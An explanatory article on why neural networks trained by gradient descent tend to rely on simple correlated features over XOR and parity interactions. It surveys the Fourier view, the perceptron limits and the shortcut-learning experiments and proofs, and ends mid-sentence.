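# Why neural networks under-use XOR and other higher-order feature interactions when simpler correlations are present

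## What XOR and higher-order interactions are, and what it means to use one

XOR, short for "exclusive or", is the logical rule that comes out true when exactly one of two bits is true. It is the smallest case of a higher-order interaction: a dependence of some outcome on several inputs jointly that no smaller subset of them reveals. Neural networks, the adjustable functions behind most current machine learning, can learn XOR from examples. But when a single other input also predicts the outcome, a trained network often relies on that input and uses the XOR little or not at all, even where the XOR is the better predictor. Researchers treat this as a case of simplicity bias, the tendency of trained networks to rely on simple features over complex ones. (A feature is any function of the input that may help predict the label, and the label is the answer the network should give.)

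The arithmetic gets easier with +1 for true and −1 for false, because XOR then turns into a product, y = −x₁x₂. There are four possible input pairs:

| x₁ | x₂ | y (XOR) | x₁·y | x₂·y | x₁x₂·y |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| −1 | −1 | −1 | +1 | +1 | −1 |
| −1 | +1 | +1 | −1 | +1 | −1 |
| +1 | −1 | +1 | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| +1 | +1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| average | | | 0 | 0 | −1 |

Suppose the four pairs are equally common. The two bits together determine the label, but knowing only one leaves it at even odds. The correlation between the first bit and the label, which is the average of x₁·y, is zero, and so is the average of x₂·y. The product x₁x₂ has a correlation of −1 with the label, so it predicts the label perfectly once its sign is flipped. Someone who screened the inputs one at a time would discard both. Guo and Barbu (2020), in *A study of local optima for learning feature interactions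 using neural networks*, make the same point about XOR data, where no statistic of one variable at a time can detect the relevant inputs.

The correlations are zero because the inputs are balanced, with each true half the time. If x₂ were true 70% of the time, x₁ alone would have a correlation of −0.4 with the label, since x₁·y always equals −x₂. An XOR in unbalanced data therefore tends to produce some first-order association, meaning a correlation between the label and one input considered on its own.

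### Parity and the order of an association

XOR extends to any number of bits. The parity of k bits, or k-parity, is true when an odd number of them are true. In ±1 notation, it is the product of the k inputs, up to an overall sign. With four random bits, someone who sees three still knows nothing about the parity, because the fourth is equally likely to make it true or false. *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (Barak, Edelman and colleagues, 2022) studies a version called sparse parity, in which the label is the parity of k bits in a longer string of n, and the learner has to find out which k. A nearly correct guess doesn't help, because the parity of any wrong subset has zero correlation with the label, even if the subset includes k − 1 of the k bits.

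The same products give an exact meaning to "order". Take a function f of n inputs, each +1 or −1. For every subset S of the inputs, let χ_S(x) be the product of the inputs in S, and let f̂(S) be the average of f(x)·χ_S(x) over all 2ⁿ possible inputs. Then

f(x) = Σ f̂(S)·χ_S(x), with the sum running over all subsets S,

and no other set of coefficients works. This is the Fourier expansion of f. Each coefficient measures how strongly f correlates with one particular parity, which is the reading that *A Brief Introduction to Fourier Analysis on the Boolean Cube* (2008) gives it. The order of an association is the number of inputs in the product: one for a single input, two for a pair, and so on. The degree of the whole function, in the usual definition that *Noise Stability of Transformer Models* (2026) also follows, is the size of the largest subset with a nonzero coefficient.

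Most functions combine terms of different orders. O'Donnell's *Analysis of Boolean Functions* gives two small examples. The maximum of two bits, which is OR in this notation, expands to ½ + ½x₁ + ½x₂ − ½x₁x₂. The majority vote of three bits expands to ½x₁ + ½x₂ + ½x₃ − ½x₁x₂x₃. Both contain an interaction, but they also contain first-order terms, so a learner that uses only single inputs already gets a good part of the answer. XOR has only the interaction term, −x₁x₂. XOR and parity are clean test cases because, with balanced inputs, all lower-order terms are uncorrelated with the output.

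### What a network needs in order to compute XOR

The perceptron, a trainable classifier from the late 1950s, multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and outputs "true" when the total exceeds a threshold t. It cannot compute XOR because the true and false rows of the table place contradictory requirements on t. The true rows require w₁ − w₂ > t and w₂ − w₁ > t, which add up to 0 > 2t. The false rows require w₁ + w₂ ≤ t and −w₁ − w₂ ≤ t, which add up to 0 ≤ 2t.

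Minsky and Papert proved a much broader result in *Perceptrons* (1969). They let the perceptron weigh the outcomes of arbitrary yes-or-no tests on the inputs, and asked how many inputs a single test must use for the perceptron to compute a given function. According to the university lecture notes *Minsky and Papert's Analysis*, tests of one input each are enough for OR, AND and majority, while parity over n bits needs at least one test that depends on all n.

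Pairing the inputs shows why. If a test ignores some bit, each input with an odd number of trues can be paired with the input that differs only in that bit, which has an even number. The test gives the same result on both inputs, so its total over all odd inputs equals its total over all even inputs. If every test ignores some bit, the perceptron's weighted sum also has equal totals over the two classes, so it can't be above the threshold on every odd input and at or below it on every even one.

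(Minsky and Papert's word for this number is also "order", and it differs a little from the Fourier degree. Majority of three has a third-order coefficient, yet a threshold on single inputs computes it. For parity the two numbers agree.)

A second layer removes the obstacle. In a two-layer ReLU network, each of p neurons computes a weighted sum of the inputs and replaces any negative result with zero; that replacement is the ReLU function, σ(u) = max(0, u). The network then combines the neurons with a second set of weights:

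f(x) = (1/p) Σ aⱼ·σ(wⱼ·x),

and the sign of f(x) is its answer. Four neurons are enough for XOR. LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, write the network down as

½·[σ(x₁ − x₂) + σ(x₂ − x₁) − σ(x₁ + x₂) − σ(−x₁ − x₂)].

Because σ(u) + σ(−u) is the absolute value of u, this equals ½(|x₁ − x₂| − |x₁ + x₂|). When the bits differ, the first absolute value is 2 and the second is 0, so the output is +1. When they agree, the output is −1.

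### Learning XOR when nothing competes

A network that can represent XOR must still learn it in training, and the standard training method is stochastic gradient descent (SGD). At each step, SGD draws a random batch of examples, computes how a small change in each weight would change the average loss on that batch, and moves all the weights a little in the direction that lowers the loss. For yes-or-no labels, the usual choice is the logistic loss, log(1 + e^(−y·f(x))), where f(x) is the network's output and y is the correct label, +1 or −1. The quantity y·f(x) is the margin, which measures how strongly the output favours the correct label and is negative when the answer is wrong. Once an example has a large margin, its loss is nearly flat, so it barely changes the weights.

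Two-layer networks trained this way do learn XOR. In *SGD Finds Then Tunes Features in Two-Layer Neural Networks*, Glasgow (2024) considered random strings of d bits, where the label is the XOR of two bits and the other d − 2 are noise. She proved that training both layers at once with ordinary SGD on the logistic loss brings the error close to zero after about d examples, multiplied by a power of log d. No method that treats all directions of the input space alike can improve on this by more than the logarithmic factor. Kernel methods, which fit weights on top of a fixed set of features, need about d² examples for the same task.

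Glasgow's proof divides training into two phases. At the start, the component of each neuron's weights that helps compute XOR is only about 1/√d of their total length. While the network's output is small, the neurons evolve almost independently, and for many of them SGD multiplies the useful component by a constant factor at each step. This growth is exponential, so the number of steps depends only on log d and the step size. In the second phase, the useful components dominate, the two layers of weights reinforce each other, and training evens out the network's performance across the four rows of the truth table.

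*Neuron Block Dynamics for XOR Classification with Zero-Margin* (Braun and Imaizumi, 2026) extends the analysis from bits to Gaussian inputs. The label depends on whether two real numbers have opposite signs, and many examples lie arbitrarily close to the boundary between the classes. The required number of examples is again d times a power of log d. The examples near the boundary make the guaranteed loss shrink much more slowly than it does for bits, but the trained network is almost always correct on examples away from the boundary.

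Higher-order interactions take more training steps to learn. Barak and colleagues trained fifteen network configurations on sparse parities, in which the label depends on k bits hidden among n, with k set to two, three or four and n to ten, twenty or thirty. The configurations included two-layer networks of various widths, single neurons with unusual activation functions, and a network that multiplies k weighted sums of the input together. All fifteen could solve the task, though not from every random start. The criterion was full accuracy in at least a fifth of 25 trials, for at least one learning rate. A simplified transformer (the architecture behind today's language models), also tested, met that criterion only with batches of at least 16 examples. The number of steps grew roughly as n to a power proportional to k, and that power increased on larger inputs.

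There are 27,405 ways to choose four bits out of thirty, and in principle about fifteen noiseless examples could be enough to identify the right one. The difficulty is the search, not a lack of information, because testing a wrong subset doesn't show how close it is to the right one. For almost all of these networks, the error stayed flat for a long time and then dropped suddenly. Barak and colleagues showed that during the plateau the network was making steady progress in its weights that did not show up in the loss or the accuracy. A flat accuracy curve is therefore weak evidence that a network is learning nothing.

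A network can fail to learn an interaction even when no simpler feature competes with it, if the order is high and data are scarce. Guo and Barbu trained networks on three-, four- and five-way XOR problems with irrelevant inputs added, keeping the amount of data fixed at 3,000 examples. The number of random restarts needed before a network fit the training data well rose faster than exponentially with the number of inputs, and they judged the task impractical with hundreds of irrelevant inputs. They set aside the two-way case because they considered it very simple. Since a network can learn two-way XOR from enough examples, the remaining question is why the same network neglects it when a simpler feature also predicts the label.

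### Predictivity, availability and use

*On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes two properties of a feature, predictivity and availability, that affect whether a network relies on it. Predictivity is the share of examples in which the feature gives the right label, so 0.5 is useless for a balanced yes-or-no question and 1 is perfect. Availability is how easily a network can extract the feature and use it. The paper varies availability by making a feature larger in the input or by passing it through layers of nonlinear transformation that the network would have to undo. An XOR is closer to the second case, because the network must compute it in a hidden layer before using it, whereas a single input bit is available from the start.

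Availability and predictivity are hard to separate fully in practice. In the experiments of *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026), raising a shortcut's correlation with the true label also raised its measured availability, so a measurement of availability partly reflects predictivity.

A network uses a feature if its output depends on that feature. In *What shapes feature representations?*, Hermann and Lampinen (2020) tested how much a network used one feature by making the other unpredictive in the test data and measuring the network's accuracy. For example, a network that follows only a simple feature that predicts the label correctly 80% of the time would still score 80% with the XOR scrambled, but would drop to chance, 50%, with the simple feature scrambled. That drop shows that its output does not depend on the XOR.

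Decodability is how well a feature can be recovered from a network's internal activations, which is different from how much the network uses it. Hermann and Lampinen measured it by freezing the trained network and fitting a separate readout, usually a linear one, to its activations. A feature can be highly decodable even if the network's output doesn't depend on it at all. For interactions, decoding x₁ and x₂ separately doesn't show that the network has computed their XOR. A linear readout on the raw inputs recovers each of them perfectly, but no linear threshold gets more than three of the four XOR rows right, and logistic regression on those rows settles on weights of zero.

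"Under-use" also needs a baseline, because some reliance on the simple feature can be correct. Hermann and colleagues measure a network's bias towards a shortcut by taking its reliance on the shortcut and subtracting the reliance that the statistically optimal classifier would show on the same data.

### How much signal goes unused

Suppose the labels are balanced and two features predict them, a simple one with predictivity 0.8 and an XOR with predictivity 0.9, and that their errors are independent given the label. The two predictivities come from a task by Hermann and Lampinen in which networks relied more on the easier feature.

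A balanced yes-or-no label has one bit of uncertainty. Knowing a feature of predictivity p leaves h(p) = −p·log₂p − (1 − p)·log₂(1 − p) bits of that uncertainty. This is 0.722 bits for the simple feature and 0.469 for the XOR, so the simple feature provides 0.278 bits of information about the label and the XOR provides 0.531.

To calculate how much information the two features supply together, we can split the examples by whether the features agree. They agree 74% of the time (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1), and their shared answer is then right 97% of the time, leaving 0.179 bits of uncertainty. In the other 26%, the XOR is right 69% of the time, leaving 0.890 bits. The weighted average is 0.364 bits, so the pair supplies 0.636 bits. This is less than the sum of what each feature supplies alone, because some of their information overlaps.

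| Features the model uses | Bits about the label | Share of the available information | Best possible accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Simple feature only | 0.278 | 44% | 80% |
| XOR only | 0.531 | 84% | 90% |
| Both | 0.636 | 100% | 90% |

A model that uses only the simple feature extracts 44% of the available information and is right 80% of the time, when 90% is possible. A model that uses only the XOR loses much less. Its accuracy is still 90%, because the best prediction follows the XOR whenever the two features disagree, but it can't adjust its confidence according to whether they agree.

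Learning the XOR as well as the simple feature would cut the lowest achievable logistic loss by about half. The average loss on fresh data cannot fall below the uncertainty about the label that remains given the features a model uses, which is 0.722 bits with only the simple feature and 0.364 bits with both. A feature with predictivity p has a correlation of 2p − 1 with the label. This is 0.8 for the XOR and 0.6 for the simple feature, so a method that ranked candidate features by correlation alone would pick the XOR.

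Researchers have offered four explanations for why a network leaves the XOR signal unused. The first is that the simple feature actively suppresses the XOR by raising the margin on most examples early in training, which shrinks the gradient that would have built up the XOR. The second is that the network learns the simple feature first and the XOR later, so whether it appears to leave the XOR unused depends on when training stops. The third is that relying on the simple feature is reasonable, because a small data set supports a first-order rule far better than it supports one interaction out of a great many candidates. The fourth attributes the bias to the architecture and the optimiser, which implies that a different network or training method would rely on the two features in different proportions.

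## The toy tasks in which a simpler feature wins

Much of the argument about under-used interactions goes back to a few artificial tasks. In each, researchers put a simple feature and a harder one into the same inputs, trained a network, and checked which feature its output depended on. Only one of these tasks used an actual XOR, while the others used features that are hard in different ways and had far more training data.

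### A linear feature against an XOR

Hermann and Lampinen's 2020 task uses 32-bit strings as inputs. The first 16 bits carry a feature that a single linear layer can extract. In the second 16, the feature is the XOR of two bits, and the other fourteen are noise. To build an example, Hermann and Lampinen chose a label. Then, separately for each half, they flipped the label with a set probability and drew 16 bits at random from the strings whose feature matched the result. The flip probability for the XOR half was always 10%, so the XOR feature had a predictivity of 0.9. They varied the predictivity of the linear feature from 0.5, where it is useless, to 1.

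They trained a five-layer network on 256 examples, using gradient descent on the whole training set at every step, and repeated each condition five times. They used the scrambling test described earlier to measure how much the network relied on each feature.

The networks relied on the XOR when the linear feature was a poor predictor, but shifted toward the linear feature as its predictivity rose. At 0.8 they already relied more on the linear feature, whereas a classifier that maximized accuracy would follow the XOR until the linear feature's predictivity passed 0.9.

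The low-predictivity runs serve as a control, showing that the same network can partly learn the XOR from 256 examples when the competing feature is weak. In runs with the linear feature at 0.65, the network learned the linear feature first, and its use of that feature peaked early and then declined as the network learned the XOR. Even so, its answers followed the XOR less than 80% of the time, and it never stopped using the linear feature.

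A method that tests every pair of bits would find 256 examples plenty. Of the 496 pairs among 32 bits, the right one has a correlation of about 0.8 with the label, while the best wrong one would typically reach about 0.2 by chance in a sample of that size. But a network isn't restricted to rules that involve exactly two bits, so it has many more candidate rules. And a network whose hidden features barely moved during training would behave like a kernel method, which needs on the order of 32², or about 1,000, examples to learn an XOR hidden among 32 bits. The task therefore doesn't show how much of the preference for the linear feature comes from the small training set.

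The input format doesn't prevent a network from learning parity. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, trained a four-layer network on 32-bit inputs to report the value of one bit and the parity of four bits through separate outputs. With enough data and training, it reached perfect test accuracy on both. The single bit doesn't help predict the parity here, so the network can lower its loss on the parity output only by learning the parity.

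### What a readout could recover

A network could compute the XOR in a hidden layer but give it no weight in its answer. Hermann and Lampinen checked for this with linear readouts of the last hidden layer. The readouts recovered the linear feature fairly well even when it was unpredictive in training, but they recovered the XOR reliably only from networks that were using it.

A linear readout would miss an XOR that the network had encoded non-linearly, so Hermann and Lampinen also fitted readouts with a hidden layer of 64 units, which can compute an XOR themselves. They fitted these readouts to 2,048 examples, eight times as many as the network had trained on. Accuracy on the XOR still fell steeply as the linear feature became more predictive. The non-linear readouts did only slightly better than linear ones fitted to the same 2,048 examples, mostly when the linear feature was moderately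 to highly predictive.

A readout could still recover a single input bit from either half with about 80% accuracy, even when the feature in that half was unpredictive, so the network had kept information about its raw inputs. If 80% holds for both bits of the XOR and the errors are independent, a readout combining them would get the XOR right when both bits were right or both were wrong, which happens 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of the time. This could explain a small advantage of the non-linear readouts even if the network had computed no part of the XOR. It therefore seems more likely that these networks never computed the XOR than that they computed it but didn't use it in their answers. This evidence comes from one hidden layer of one small network.

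Readouts on untrained networks gave some indication of which feature would win. A linear readout recovered the linear feature with about 75% accuracy, against 50% for guessing, but could not recover the XOR at all. Hermann and Lampinen found the same pattern with images of coloured, textured shapes. When colour and shape both predicted the label perfectly, a readout on the trained network recovered colour almost perfectly and shape much less well. In some layers, shape was harder to recover than it had been before training. When shape and texture both predicted the label, the readout recovered shape better. In both cases, the feature that was easier to recover after training had also been easier to recover from the untrained network.

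### Slabs, and how they relate to XOR

*The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) used much larger training sets and harder features that were perfectly reliable. Each input is a list of numbers, usually fifty. The simple feature is a "linear" coordinate, in which all positive examples lie between 0.1 and 1 and all negative ones between −1 and −0.1, so a single threshold separates them. The harder features are "slab" coordinates. In a 3-slab coordinate, the negative examples lie in a band around zero and the positive ones in two bands, one on each side. A 5-slab or 7-slab coordinate has more bands, with the classes alternating. Shah and colleagues define a feature's simplicity by the number of linear pieces a decision boundary needs to classify perfectly using that feature alone, which is one for the linear coordinate and k − 1 for a k-slab.

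A slab depends non-linearly on a single coordinate, so it isn't an interaction between inputs. Plotting the label against that coordinate reveals the whole pattern, whereas plotting it against either bit of an XOR shows no relationship.

A two-bit XOR is a 3-slab along the diagonal, because with bits written as +1 and −1, the sum x₁ + x₂ is 0 when the XOR is true and −2 or +2 when it is false. The sum of four bits takes five values, and parity alternates from one to the next, so four-bit parity is a 5-slab. This matters because a fully connected network with the usual random starting weights, trained by plain SGD, is not inherently biased toward the original axes over the diagonals. Shah and colleagues also rotated their data at random, so the networks had to learn the slab's direction as well as its bands. In that respect a slab is a reasonable stand-in for a parity, although none of these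 experiments used bits and the slab results are not direct evidence about XOR.

### Complete reliance on the simple feature

Shah and colleagues used a similar scrambling test, replacing one feature's values in the test inputs with values drawn at random. They scored how well the network's outputs still ranked positive examples above negative ones, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

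In the basic version of the task, the input has one linear coordinate and 49 slabs, each of which predicts the label perfectly. Scrambling the linear coordinate reduced the score to 0.5. Scrambling all the slabs left the score at 1.00 and hardly changed the distribution of the network's raw outputs, so the slabs weren't adding confidence either. Fully connected, convolutional and recurrent networks all gave this result. When Shah and colleagues removed the linear coordinate, networks trained on the same number of examples, 40,000 to 50,000, learned the slabs and reached 100% accuracy.

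Two variations help rule out explanations based on search. The network still relied only on the single linear coordinate when the number of slabs was raised to 249, and when the input was cut to two coordinates, one linear and one 7-slab. In the second case, there was hardly anything to search through.

Shah and colleagues also proved a version of the result for a network with one hidden layer of ReLU neurons. The inputs contain one linear coordinate, one 3-slab coordinate and many noise coordinates. Training adjusts only the first layer and uses the hinge loss, which is zero once an example's margin reaches 1. After a single pass through the data, the test error is close to zero, and the weights on the linear coordinate are roughly √d times as large as those on the slab, where d is the number of coordinates.

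The linear coordinate wins because its gradient pushes each neuron's weight in the same direction by about the same amount at every step, starting with the first. On the slab coordinate, the positive examples lie on both sides of zero, so their gradients cancel except for a remainder proportional to the neuron's current weight on that coordinate. That weight starts out tiny, so it grows slowly. The proof ends as the examples approach a margin of 1, where the hinge loss stops providing a gradient. It doesn't cover the logistic loss, which never reaches exactly zero.

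The same paper contains the best-known image version of the task. Each picture joins a handwritten digit from the MNIST collection to a small photograph from the CIFAR-10 collection. One class pairs the digit 0 with an automobile, the other the digit 1 with a truck. Shah and colleagues trained four standard image networks on 50,000 of these pictures, and all four classified them essentially perfectly. With the photographs scrambled, the ranking score stayed at 1.00. With the digits scrambled, it fell to between 0.50 and 0.52. Yet the photographs contain nearly all the information needed, since one of the four networks, GoogLeNet, reached 95.4% accuracy when trained on automobiles and trucks alone. Other choices of digits and photographs gave almost the same scores. (*From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) describes a method that does get networks to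 use the CIFAR half.)

These perfect-feature results are easy to overinterpret. When the simple feature is always right, a network can ignore the others without losing accuracy on data like the training data. Its accuracy suffers only if the simple feature later becomes misleading or someone tampers with it.

### When the bias costs accuracy

The noisy version is the stronger evidence because its simple feature is less predictive than the complex ones. Shah and colleagues moved 10% of the examples into a zone of the linear coordinate where a threshold does no better than guessing, which reduces that coordinate's predictivity to 95%. The other 49 coordinates are 7-slabs, each 100% predictive.

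Networks trained on the slabs alone reached about 100% test accuracy with 40,000 examples. When the data also included the noisy linear coordinate, six fully connected networks of different widths and depths scored between 94.0% and 94.9%. Scrambling the linear coordinate cut their accuracy to about 50%, while scrambling the slabs barely changed it. Adding this less predictive feature raised the error from about zero to more than 5%, even though the test data came from the same distribution as the training data.

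Poor training settings are unlikely to explain why the simpler feature wins. For each network, Shah and colleagues tried 180 combinations of learning rate, batch size, weight decay and momentum, allowed up to 10 million updates, and kept the combination with the best accuracy on held-out data.

Training accuracy was 98.4% for the smallest network and at least 99.5% for the others, well above the 95% that the linear coordinate supports. About 4,000 of the 40,000 training examples lay in the uninformative zone, and any one slab would have been enough to classify all of them correctly. The networks instead fitted most of them in ways that didn't generalise to new data. Training also stopped once the loss fell below 0.01, so a network that had memorised its hard examples had no further chance to learn the slabs, and by then there was little gradient left to learn them from.

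### Attempts to remove the bias

Shah and colleagues tried several standard remedies on these tasks, and most failed. The networks still relied on the simple feature when trained with the optimisers Adam or RMSProp instead of SGD, with any of four activation functions, with dropout (randomly switching off neurons during training), or with starting weights ten times larger or smaller than usual.

An ensemble, which averages the predictions of several separately trained networks, helps when its members make different mistakes. To test ensembles, Shah and colleagues raised the noise until the linear coordinate was right only 75% of the time, and chose a training set small enough for single networks to overfit. Ensembles of three, five and ten networks all stayed at 75%, because every member relied on the same coordinate and got the same examples wrong. On data with only 5-slabs, where no feature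 is simpler than the rest, different networks relied on different slabs. Single networks again scored about 75%, but an ensemble of ten improved the result by about 20%. Because the training set was deliberately small, these results are weaker evidence about what would happen with plentiful data.

Adversarial training, which trains a network on inputs that an attacker has altered slightly to do the most harm, was no more successful. On a mixture of 5-slabs and 7-slabs, networks trained this way resisted small alterations by combining several 5-slabs but still ignored the 7-slabs, even though using every reliable feature would have forced an attacker to disturb more of them. When Shah and colleagues allowed alterations large enough that only a network using both kinds of slab could resist them, training failed and accuracy fell to 50%.

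On the digit-and-photograph images, adversarial training raised accuracy under attack from about zero to between 98% and 99%. Shah and colleagues report that the networks again did not rely on the photographs at all. However, their table gives accuracies of about 50% with the CIFAR half scrambled, which would mean that the networks did depend on the photographs. That contradicts the text and all the other results, so the column most likely shows the accuracy with the digits scrambled.

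Changing the initial weights did affect which features the network used. Shah and colleagues took a network that already classified by 7-slabs and trained it further on data with a linear coordinate added. It still relied partly on the slabs but began to use the linear coordinate too. When they blended its weights half and half with random ones before this further training, it came to rely on the linear coordinate alone. A network can therefore keep some of its reliance on the harder feature through training, but only if it starts close to a solution that uses that feature.

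### Varying availability separately

In both 2020 papers, the simple feature and the harder one are different kinds of function, so it is hard to tell what gives the simple one its advantage. Hermann and colleagues built a task in which the two features can be the same kind of function and differ only in how strongly they appear in the input. Each feature is a single number drawn from a bell curve whose centre depends on the label. To construct the 100-dimensional input, they multiply each number by its own amplification factor and its own random direction, then add the two resulting vectors. The distance between a feature's two class centres sets its predictivity, and its amplification factor sets its availability.

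The core feature always had a predictivity of 0.9, and the shortcut had at most that. After training on 3,200 examples, Hermann and colleagues presented the network with a 30-by-30 grid of combinations of the two features and recorded its answers. Reliance on the shortcut is

reliance = (2/n)·(|Σ ŷ·sign(z_s)| − |Σ ŷ·sign(z_c)|),

where n is the number of grid points, ŷ is the network's answer (1 for the positive class, 0 for the negative), and z_s and z_c are the values of the shortcut and the core feature. It is +1 for a network that follows only the shortcut and −1 for one that follows only the core feature. The shortcut bias, as before, is the excess over the best possible classifier's score.

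When the two features were equally predictive, networks favoured the more amplified one. If the difference in amplification was large enough, they favoured it even when it was less predictive. In a test where the shortcut had a predictivity of 0.85 and 64 times the core feature's amplification, deeper networks were more biased towards the shortcut.

Networks with linear activations, which can only compute a weighted sum of their inputs however many layers they have, were nearly unbiased. One hidden layer of ReLU or tanh neurons was enough to create a bias. The best classifier for the task is linear, so the non-linear networks could have computed it, but they learned a worse one. This result doesn't carry over directly to XOR, because a linear network can't compute XOR at all and would depend entirely on the linear feature in Hermann and Lampinen's task.

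Another experiment by Hermann and colleagues is closer to the XOR case. They amplified both features equally but passed only the core feature through random non-linear layers, and the networks again favoured the shortcut.

They also offered a theoretical account for very wide two-layer networks, whose training is approximately a kernel method. Let a₁ and a₂ be the amplifications of the two features, and let μ₁ and μ₂ measure how far apart each feature places the two classes. For each feature, they calculated how much the network's predictions change when that feature is rescaled. In a linear network the two responses are always equal. In a ReLU network their difference has the same sign as

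a₁²μ₁² − a₂²μ₂²,

so the network leans towards the feature with the larger product of amplification and class separation. For equally predictive features, this is the more available one. The derivation relies on a quadratic approximation to the ReLU kernel and on tightly clustered classes, and the difference appears only in the ninth derivative, all the lower ones being equal. It supports the direction of the bias much better than it supports any particular size.

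The paper's next experiment used photographs of birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds, where the bird predicted the label 99% of the time. As the background became more predictive, an image network's accuracy on birds with mismatched backgrounds dropped far more than an optimal classifier's would. Shrinking the background or removing its colour reduced the effect, as expected if availability were part of the cause.

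### How the tasks compare

The tasks differ on the points that matter most for interpreting a neglected XOR.

| Task | Core feature | Interaction between inputs? | Predictivity of simple feature | Predictivity of core feature | Training examples |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Linear feature and XOR | XOR of two bits | Yes | 0.5 to 1 | 0.9 | 256 |
| Linear coordinate and slabs | 5-slabs or 7-slabs | No | 1 | 1 | 40,000 to 50,000 |
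| Noisy linear coordinate and slabs | 7-slabs | No | 0.95 | 1 | 40,000 |
| Digits and photographs | Automobile or truck | Not controlled | Almost 1 | At least 0.95 | 50,000 |
| Amplified and weaker feature | A weaker copy of the same kind of feature | No | 0.5 to 0.9 | 0.9 | 3,200 |

The XOR task is the only one with a controlled interaction, and it has by far the smallest training set. Its core feature is also wrong 10% of the time, so a network that fits the training data has to memorise exceptions whichever feature it uses. The result is consistent with the view that the simple feature is a sensible choice when data are scarce.

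The noisy slab task is much harder to explain that way. Its core features predict the label perfectly, the network can learn them on their own from the same number of examples, and ignoring them lowers its accuracy by about five points. However, the task doesn't involve an interaction between separate inputs. The amplification task shows that a preference can arise even between two linear features, which suggests that the neglect of XOR may be part of a broader tendency rather than a special difficulty with interactions.

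None of the founding experiments combined a true interaction, a perfect core feature and abundant data. Later studies of Boolean tasks did, by drawing fresh examples at every training step. More recent work also varies the amount of data. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, predict that networks move from simple to complex features as the training set grows, and found such transitions on a partly synthetic benchmark. Paren (2026), in *Sometimes less is more*, returned to parity and built inputs from blocks of bits, each carrying the parity of a hidden half of its bits. Lengthening a block makes its parity harder to learn, and random label flips set its predictivity, so the experimenter can control the difficulty and predictivity of true interactions separately. The training sets range from thousands of examples to an unlimited supply.

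## The view that gradient descent suppresses the interaction

LaBonte and Muthukumar make the strongest case that training itself keeps a network from learning the interaction. They prove that the network comes to rely mainly on a single bit correlated with the label, even though the XOR always gives the correct label and the network gets fresh examples at every step.

### An XOR with one correlated bit

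Each input has d bits, written as +1 or −1. The label is y = −x₁x₂, the XOR of the first two bits, with no noise, so a network that computes the XOR is always right. The third bit, x₃, matches the label except in a fraction q < 1/2 of the examples, and the other d − 3 bits are random. The examples in which x₃ matches the label form the majority group, and the rest form the minority group. With q = 0.1, a network that copies x₃ is right on every majority example and wrong on every minority example, so its accuracy is 90%.

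The network is the two-layer ReLU network described earlier, and SGD trains both layers on the logistic loss. Each neuron's input weights w start in a random direction with length θ, and its output weight a starts at either +θ or −θ, where θ is small. If q were 0.5, the third bit would carry no information, and this would be the setting in which Glasgow proved that the network learns XOR.

### Why the single bit gets a head start

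At the start of training, the output is close to zero on every input, so all examples have the same weight in the gradient. Per unit of learning rate, gradient descent then moves a neuron's input weights by

a·E[y·x·1(w·x > 0)],

where E is the average over examples and the last factor is 1 when the neuron is on and 0 when it is off. (LaBonte and Muthukumar use twice the usual logistic loss, which has the same effect as doubling the learning rate.)

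The pull on w₃, the weight on the third bit, depends on the product y·x₃. This product is +1 in the majority group and −1 in the minority group, so it averages 1 − 2q. A neuron with random weights is active on about half the examples, so the pull is about a(½ − q), or 0.4a when q = 0.1. The pull is this large even if the neuron starts with zero weight on x₃.

A neuron with a positive output weight helps compute the XOR if it responds to the difference x₁ − x₂. This difference is +2 or −2 when the label is positive, and those two kinds of example push the weights in opposite directions. If the neuron is on equally often for both, the pushes cancel. Its random starting weights turn it on slightly more often for one kind, which leaves a small net push. This imbalance comes only from examples where the rest of the weighted sum is so close to zero that the first two bits decide whether the neuron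 is on.

Let s be the length of the neuron's XOR component, the part of w that lies along this direction. LaBonte and Muthukumar show that the pull is (√2/4)·|a| times the probability of such an example. The rest of the sum roughly follows a bell curve with standard deviation θ, so the probability is about 1.13·s/θ and the pull is about 0.4·|a|·s/θ. For a random direction in d dimensions, s/θ is typically 1/√d. With d = 100 the pull towards the XOR is therefore about 0.04·|a|, a tenth of the pull towards x₃ at q = 0.1. (Neurons with a negative output weight behave the same way with x₁ + x₂ in place of x₁ − x₂.)

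The gap widens for harder interactions. Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024), in *Complexity Matters*, calculated the initial gradients when both competing features are parities, and found that each additional bit in a parity shrinks its gradient by another factor of about √n, where n is the length of the input. In one of their experiments, the simple feature is the parity of four bits and the core feature is the parity of ten, so the core feature's initial gradient is smaller by a factor of about n³.

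### From a head start to control of the output

Gradient descent pushes w₃ towards the sign of a, but w₃ starts with the opposite sign in about half of the neurons. In these neurons, w₃ starts about θ/√d from zero and moves by about 0.4ηθ per step, where η is the learning rate. At d = 100 and η = 0.05, it typically crosses zero in about five steps. LaBonte and Muthukumar call this sign alignment Phase Ia.

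Every neuron now supports the shortcut. Neurons with a positive output weight respond more strongly when x₃ = +1 and raise the output, while those with a negative output weight respond more strongly when x₃ = −1 and lower it. The two layers then reinforce each other. As long as the XOR component is negligible, w₃ changes at the rate (½ − q)a and a changes at the rate (½ − q)w₃, so both grow exponentially. With q = 0.1 and η = 0.05, they grow by about 2% per step and double about every 35 steps.

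The XOR component also grows exponentially in what LaBonte and Muthukumar call Phase Ib. They state that nothing suppresses it during this phase, but it is much smaller than the x₃ component. After a number of steps proportional to log log(d)/η, the weight on x₃ dominates in every neuron, and the network's answer equals x₃ on nearly all inputs.

### How a fitted majority shuts off the gradient

Once the network's output is no longer small, the examples stop counting equally. In the gradient of the logistic loss, an example with margin γ has a weight of 1/(1 + e^γ). An example starts with a margin of 0 and a weight of 0.5. By the time the network fits it with a margin of 3, its weight is 0.047, less than a tenth of what it was at the start.

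A network that follows x₃ has opposite margins on the two groups, about +γ on the majority and −γ on the minority. The minority examples therefore gain weight as the majority examples lose it. Every example pushes the network towards the XOR, whichever group it belongs to, so the gradient available for learning the XOR depends on the average weight across both groups:

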